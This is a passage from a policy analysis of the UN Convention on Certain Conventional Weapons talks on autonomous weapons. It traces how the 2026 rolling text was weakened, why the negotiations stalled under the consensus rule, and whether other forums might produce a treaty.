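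States changed the text several more times before the expert group adopted it on the night of 4 September. An early version called for weapons with predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable effects. The December version left these requirements out, the July draft included similar ones, and the final version dropped them again. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) attributes the weakening of the final text to states including Russia and the United States. The dropped requirements were the closest equivalent to the transparency that Ploughshares wanted for moderate-risk systems.

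According to the United Nations transcript, the chair also recorded that delegations should understand the definition to cover a weapon that chooses its own targets from a category, such as tanks. The definition apparently excludes a weapon that attacks a specific group its users have already identified, such as a particular formation. The rules could therefore cover the same anti-armour munition in one attack but not another, depending on how its users direct it. Türkiye added that it did not read the text as requiring constant, direct human control.

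### Weapons that target people

The rolling text does not prohibit antipersonnel autonomous weapons, which is its largest departure from Ploughshares' proposal. The December version would at least have restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects", but the July draft removed the restriction. (Neither has a rule on autonomy in nuclear weapons, which is unsurprising in talks about conventional ones.)

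In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons attacked people without a significant risk of breaking international humanitarian law (IHL). A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and a machine may not recognise this. The ICRC also feared that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons. The final text deals only with IHL, so it would do little about police use.

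SIPRI's experts were evenly split over the Beta-100. Its defenders answered that the people who activate it make the legal judgement, and that existing practice allows some delay between that judgement and the attack. Strict limits on time and area could then keep the judgement valid. The objection about surrender seems stronger for this weapon, since many wounded soldiers cannot raise their arms and a lot can change in a trench in 20 minutes. Better sensors might weaken that objection, but they would not resolve the concern that it is degrading for a machine to select a person from data. However, Bruun found that participants rarely explained such ethical concerns in any depth.

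Ploughshares' treaty would also cover more weapons that do not kill than the final text does. It put systems that can immobilise civilians in the high-risk category. The final text defines a weapon by what it can do, so a weapon that can kill is covered even when an army uses it only to injure or damage. A device that could never kill might not be covered.

### Legal form and the case for negotiating later

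Ploughshares wanted a legally binding instrument, but the expert group's mandate was to write elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". France reminded delegates on 3 September that the text was not a treaty, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting. The next day, Türkiye denied that the text created any new legal obligations or should serve as a step towards a binding instrument. It said that even the word "must" referred only to obligations that states already had.

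Supporters of a treaty mostly accepted the text anyway. In its statement of 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for a prohibition on weapons that target people but said such changes "can wait for negotiations". The ICRC also thought the July draft was strong enough to start from. The chair reasoned similarly when he removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and "should" might have weakened existing duties, so he left the matter to possible future negotiations.

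This was a sensible position, because rejecting the text would not have produced a ban on antipersonnel weapons and would have put at risk the detailed measures on control, which are better than anything in Ploughshares' submission. But under the consensus rule, negotiators would need the agreement of the states that had just insisted on the cuts. A week after the text was adopted, Russia repeated that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria regretted the late deletions but wanted to use the text as the basis for a negotiating mandate. The Review Conference in November did not agree on a mandate, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), so nobody has yet had the chance to close the gaps this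 way.

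## Why the talks stalled, according to Ploughshares and others

By spring 2021 Ploughshares considered the Geneva talks stalled and was asking where else states might negotiate. The Ploughshares Monitor's *We need to restart talks on regulating autonomous weapons—now* (2021) mentions three causes without ranking them: the pandemic, the consensus rule and the major powers' pursuit of military advantage.

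### Three causes and two alternatives

The pandemic delayed the talks by about a year but explains little else about why they stalled. In 2020 the expert group met for only one week, in September, partly in Geneva and partly online. The CCW's annual meeting in November, which would have set the schedule for 2021, did not take place. But states had already failed in 2019 to agree on formal work towards a legal instrument, and they again failed to agree on this when the group met three times in 2021.

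The second cause Ploughshares gave for the stall was the consensus rule, which had kept states from agreeing even on how long their meetings should last. Campaigners and sympathetic governments feared that states would never agree unanimously on a ban.

On military advantage, the article quotes Will Roper, a former US Air Force acquisition chief, who wanted to "get AI out into combat" because a country that fell behind might never catch up. The United States was worried mainly about China. Australia, the United Kingdom and South Korea were looking to buy loitering munitions with growing autonomy, and Russia had been the most vocal opponent of a ban for six years.

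These last two causes produce a deadlock only in combination. The consensus rule would not block a treaty if every state wanted one. If the CCW took votes, a majority could adopt a treaty over the objections of Russia or the United States, although neither would have to join it.

Ploughshares also reported a more favourable view of the CCW from Neil Renic, a researcher at the University of Hamburg. He believed that its discussions of the technology, law and ethics of these weapons had helped build support for a ban or regulation, but he accepted that the CCW's deficiencies were driving campaigners and some states to consider other venues. His view is compatible with Ploughshares' complaint, since a forum can be useful for learning even if it is bad for making decisions.

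An article from later that year gives an example of such learning. The Ploughshares Monitor's *Unacceptable risk and autonomous weapons* (2021) recalls the November 2017 session, where powerful countries began by calling autonomous weapons a concern for the distant future. Over lunch, a side event showed *Slaughterbots*, a short film by the Future of Life Institute in which anyone can buy tiny drones that hunt and kill chosen people. Afterwards those claims sounded "less strident" to the writer. This is one observer's impression of the mood in a room, and a mood is not a change of policy. (The writer was presumably Marijan, so the anecdote also makes it more likely that she attended that session, for which the coalition had listed her.)

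Ploughshares saw two alternatives to the CCW. States could negotiate outside the UN, as they had on landmines, or go through the General Assembly. It said both would be hard in a "divided and tense" world, but said little about how their difficulties would differ. Either would need committed champions, such as Austria, Brazil and perhaps Belgium, with support from the ICRC and civil society. These champions would also have to engage with the United States, Australia and Russia. Engaging these opponents is the harder task, because a new forum can proceed without their consent but cannot make them take part.

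### What Marijan added in 2025 and 2026

In Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* (winter 2025), Marijan wrote that the consensus rule had in effect given every delegation a veto. She said Russia used it enthusiastically while others "quietly welcomed the cover". She thought the talks lacked political will, and perhaps imagination.

Marijan wrote that few states were prepared to prohibit what they increasingly saw as the future of warfare. This is a more useful explanation than a lack of political will, which comes close to restating that states did not agree. When the talks began in 2014, autonomous weapons seemed speculative, and some states pledged not to pursue more autonomous systems. By 2025, autonomy had spread to drones, sensors, targeting software and command networks. That June, 117 Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airbases. People chose the targets, but a drone that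 had locked on could finish the attack even if it lost contact with its operator.

If that is right, the drawback of Renic's incubator is that while states talk and learn, they also acquire weapons that they would then have to give up.

Marijan credited the CCW with helping states see that they needed a two-tier approach. But she thought it had "likely exhausted its usefulness" and expected governments to decide in 2026 whether to stay, move to another forum or fall back on voluntary pledges.

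Prospects for a voluntary agreement soon looked worse. In February 2026, Spain hosted the third summit on responsible military AI (REAIM). Only 35 countries endorsed its outcome document, compared with roughly 60 at the previous summit in Seoul, according to The Ploughshares Monitor's *Canada's Moon Moment* (2026). China and the United States were not among the 35, and CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* says Israel and Russia also refused. That spring, in The Ploughshares Monitor's *Canada in the Crosswinds* (2026), Marijan described the United States and China as apparently "disengaged" from many efforts to limit military AI.

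By summer Marijan was less ready to dismiss the CCW and called its future "genuinely uncertain". She proposed that middle powers such as Canada keep up the pressure in UN forums while also working with like-minded states outside them, for example on common procurement standards and rules on accountability. No state could veto this outside work, but it would not restrain the biggest spenders. Marijan noted that the budget of the Pentagon's office for drone warfare was set to rise from $226 million to $54 billion in 2027.

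### Deadlock in 2021 and 2022

The first serious test after Ploughshares' spring article was the Review Conference of December 2021. The expert group met just before the conference and could not agree on a substantive report. Boulanin writes in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that Russia, India and Cuba objected to most of the draft. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) reports that Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a binding protocol at the conference.

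*Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022) reports that the conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" and gave it ten days of meetings in 2022. Ploughshares had predicted this outcome shortly beforehand, writing that the most anyone expected was a proposal to continue talking. Sixteen states, including Austria, Brazil and Switzerland, issued a statement against abuse of the consensus practice. The statement did not name Russia but was plainly aimed at it.

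In March 2022, weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to adopt the expert group's agenda. It complained that sanctions had stopped some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. The group spent two of its five days on this dispute before the Brazilian chair made the other three informal. Human Rights Watch considered those three days largely wasted because they took place behind closed doors and had no procedural weight. Boulanin saw some benefit, since the normal rules no longer applied and delegations could discuss one another's written proposals.

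Russia came to the July session with a full delegation and more procedural objections. Russia and India tried to stop non-governmental organisations from commenting on the draft report, and interrupted one speaker. Canada, the United States and many others defended the speaker, and the chair let the organisation continue. The group adopted a report only after removing most of its substance, leaving a recommendation to "intensify" work in 2023.

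The 2022 talks made more progress than the written record shows. Boulanin found that the gap between states had narrowed and that most now accepted a two-tier approach. Even the United States acknowledged that its proposal for voluntary good practices could be compatible with such an approach. This supports Renic's argument, because governments did shift their positions, but the consensus rule kept those shifts out of the report.

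### The 2023 mandate and the growth in support

In 2023, with the war in Ukraine continuing, the same states gave the group a three-year mandate to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Some agreement was therefore possible despite the consensus rule and rivalry between the great powers. The wording seems to have made this mandate acceptable because it let states that opposed a treaty discuss an instrument's content without settling its legal form.

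The mandate also gave the group an end date. According to Reaching Critical Will, the chair urged delegations before the March 2026 session not to suggest new ideas, because he wanted to send a finished text to the Review Conference in November. When that session began, more than 40 states supported negotiations based on the rolling text. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reported that the number had passed 70 by the end of the week, after a group of African states and others joined the call. Midway through the Review Conference, the Stop Killer Robots coalition counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

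These numbers do not form a single trend, because the March figures cover states that wanted to negotiate from a particular text, while the November figure covers supporters of a binding instrument in general. Human Rights Watch had already counted more than 70 states in favour of a new treaty in 2022, so part of the apparent growth came from states that had long wanted a treaty and now thought the text good enough to start from. Even so, if all 98 states are parties to the convention, they make up more than three-quarters of its 128 members.

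### The compromise of 21 November 2026

The Review Conference began badly on the Monday, when Russia blocked the agenda. Later in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states were willing to try for one within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the proposal as it shrank. Løvold favours a treaty, and his judgements reflect that, but the sequence of drafts is informative in itself:

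| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
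| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

States adopted the last version. The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Any member can block that recommendation or the later adoption of a protocol.

Russia's last objections were to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", even though the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". By then the draft no longer promised a treaty, so Russia was refusing to negotiate even something that might be non-binding. Its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

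Ziegler notes that the United States also opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text, although the final objections he describes are Russia's.

The states that wanted a treaty gave up the word "protocol", then any commitment to binding rules, and finally the word "negotiate". They had reason to settle, since the group's mandate was about to expire and a failed conference might have left them with no talks.

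Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called it disappointing and the lowest common denominator. A comparison with the 2021 mandate is fairer than either reaction. Under that mandate the group had to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and under the new one it has to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". After five years the group must still "elaborate", and any state can still block agreement, but the group now has to write a single document and has a draft to work from. That is progress, though very little for a majority of this size.

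No comment by Ploughshares on the November outcome was found, though it may well have made one. The previous winter, Marijan had written that the best outcome in 2026 might be a framework that keeps people legally and ethically responsible "even as their control grows thinner". The text that the expert group adopted in September roughly fits that description, except that it has no legal force.

### Rival explanations

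In 2022 Human Rights Watch called the consensus rule the primary difficulty, whereas Ploughshares had not ranked the causes it identified. Human Rights Watch also cited the lack of a common purpose, the absence of deadlines and attempts to exclude civil society.

The delegations lack a common purpose, which is a deeper problem than their disagreement over wording. Some came to Geneva to defend weapons that others wanted to ban. In July 2022 Russia praised autonomous weapons because they cannot panic, and Cuba replied that a human tendency to panic might be a good thing. Such delegations have little reason to compromise, which helps explain why concessions did not win Russia over in November 2026.

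Deadlines have had mixed results. The group finished a text in the last year of its mandate, and the approaching end helped the chair keep new ideas out. But the Review Conference was also a deadline, and it ended in a postponement. A state that is content without a treaty can wait, which leaves the states that want a result under pressure to accept less.

Human Rights Watch has also changed its advice. In 2022 it argued that the CCW had "run its course" and told states to negotiate elsewhere. In September 2026 it urged them to adopt the draft text and agree at the Review Conference to start negotiations (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The change made sense once a usable text existed, but it suggests its earlier judgment was premature.

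Other critics blame the campaigners. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer fault them for modelling their strategy on earlier campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers. Those were recognisable types of weapon, whereas autonomy is a function that many weapons can have. Marijan came close to conceding the point in 2025, when she wrote that the technology was no longer confined to a handful of systems and that civil society would need to "think creatively". The SIPRI researcher Blanchard makes a related criticism in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026), arguing that a "ban or bust" debate gives people too narrow an idea of success and may hide points on which states already agree.

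These criticisms best fit the earlier years, when campaigners and sympathetic states spoke mostly of a ban on fully autonomous weapons and struggled to define them. They explain much less about the period after 2022, because most states had by then moved to a two-tier approach. An all-or-nothing attitude did not cause the failure of November 2026 either, since the treaty's supporters gave way on almost everything.

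Governments that oppose a treaty would dispute that the talks stalled. According to Boulanin, the British, Russian and US-led proposals of 2022 were all based on the view that existing IHL is sufficient. If it is, the talks are about how to apply it, and declining to add new law is a legitimate result. The United States added that "form should follow function", meaning that states should agree on the substance before deciding whether to make it binding.

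This position explains much of what happened in November 2026, including draft language under which a protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". It does not explain why Russia fought over agendas and who could speak. It is also a poor reason to refuse to negotiate a document that might only restate the law, although a government might fear that the talks would go further. Military advantage, or Russia's wider quarrel with Western governments, better explains those episodes. Arms Control Association's *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* similarly blames mistrust among states and possibly misplaced confidence in technological solutions.

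### Whether other forums have moved faster

The General Assembly has acted faster than the CCW, but its actions commit states to less. Its 2023 request for views, which Ploughshares answered, required a vote rather than consensus. Secretary-General Guterres wanted negotiations on strict limits to finish by 2026, a timetable that Computer Weekly said ignored "basic realities". The Assembly has since adopted more resolutions, but Marijan found those from 2025 more muted than the previous year's.

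In June 2026, governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva for three days at the UN General Assembly's request to discuss military AI, a broader subject than autonomous weapons. According to Klare (2026), it was the first such UN meeting, and the United States did not attend. None of this was treaty negotiation, and the most detailed text still comes from the CCW.

Supporters of a treaty, however, had not yet seriously tried to pursue one through Assembly votes, so the Assembly's record does not show that voting fails. Brazil, Chile and Mexico said in December 2021 that they would consider another path, but the main advocates kept their hopes on the CCW until the Review Conference. In August 2026 the Austrian ambassador, Kmentt (2026), hoped that the expert group's text would become the basis for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*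 (2026) demanded a negotiating mandate from the conference, and ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* called for one too. These advocates have less reason to wait for the CCW after November.

Human Rights Watch's 2022 report sets out the precedents for leaving. States negotiated the treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) in independent processes, and the General Assembly started the one that produced the nuclear ban treaty of 2017. All three began in frustration with a forum that worked by consensus. (Marijan's 2025 article mistakenly lists cluster munitions among the weapons with a CCW protocol. They are in fact one of the better examples of what states can do outside it.)

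The nuclear treaty also shows the limits of this route, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia, the United States or China would leave out countries with some of the most advanced programmes. Ploughshares' research assistant Kianna Low-A-Chee offered a partial answer in The Ploughshares Monitor's *A World in Flux* (2025). She pointed out that armies used landmines and cluster munitions widely before the bans, and that sustained moral and political pressure can bring states' behaviour closer to a norm. It is more plausible that such pressure would work against a weapon that leaves visible victims and recognisable remnants. With an autonomous drone, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a person or the software chose the target.
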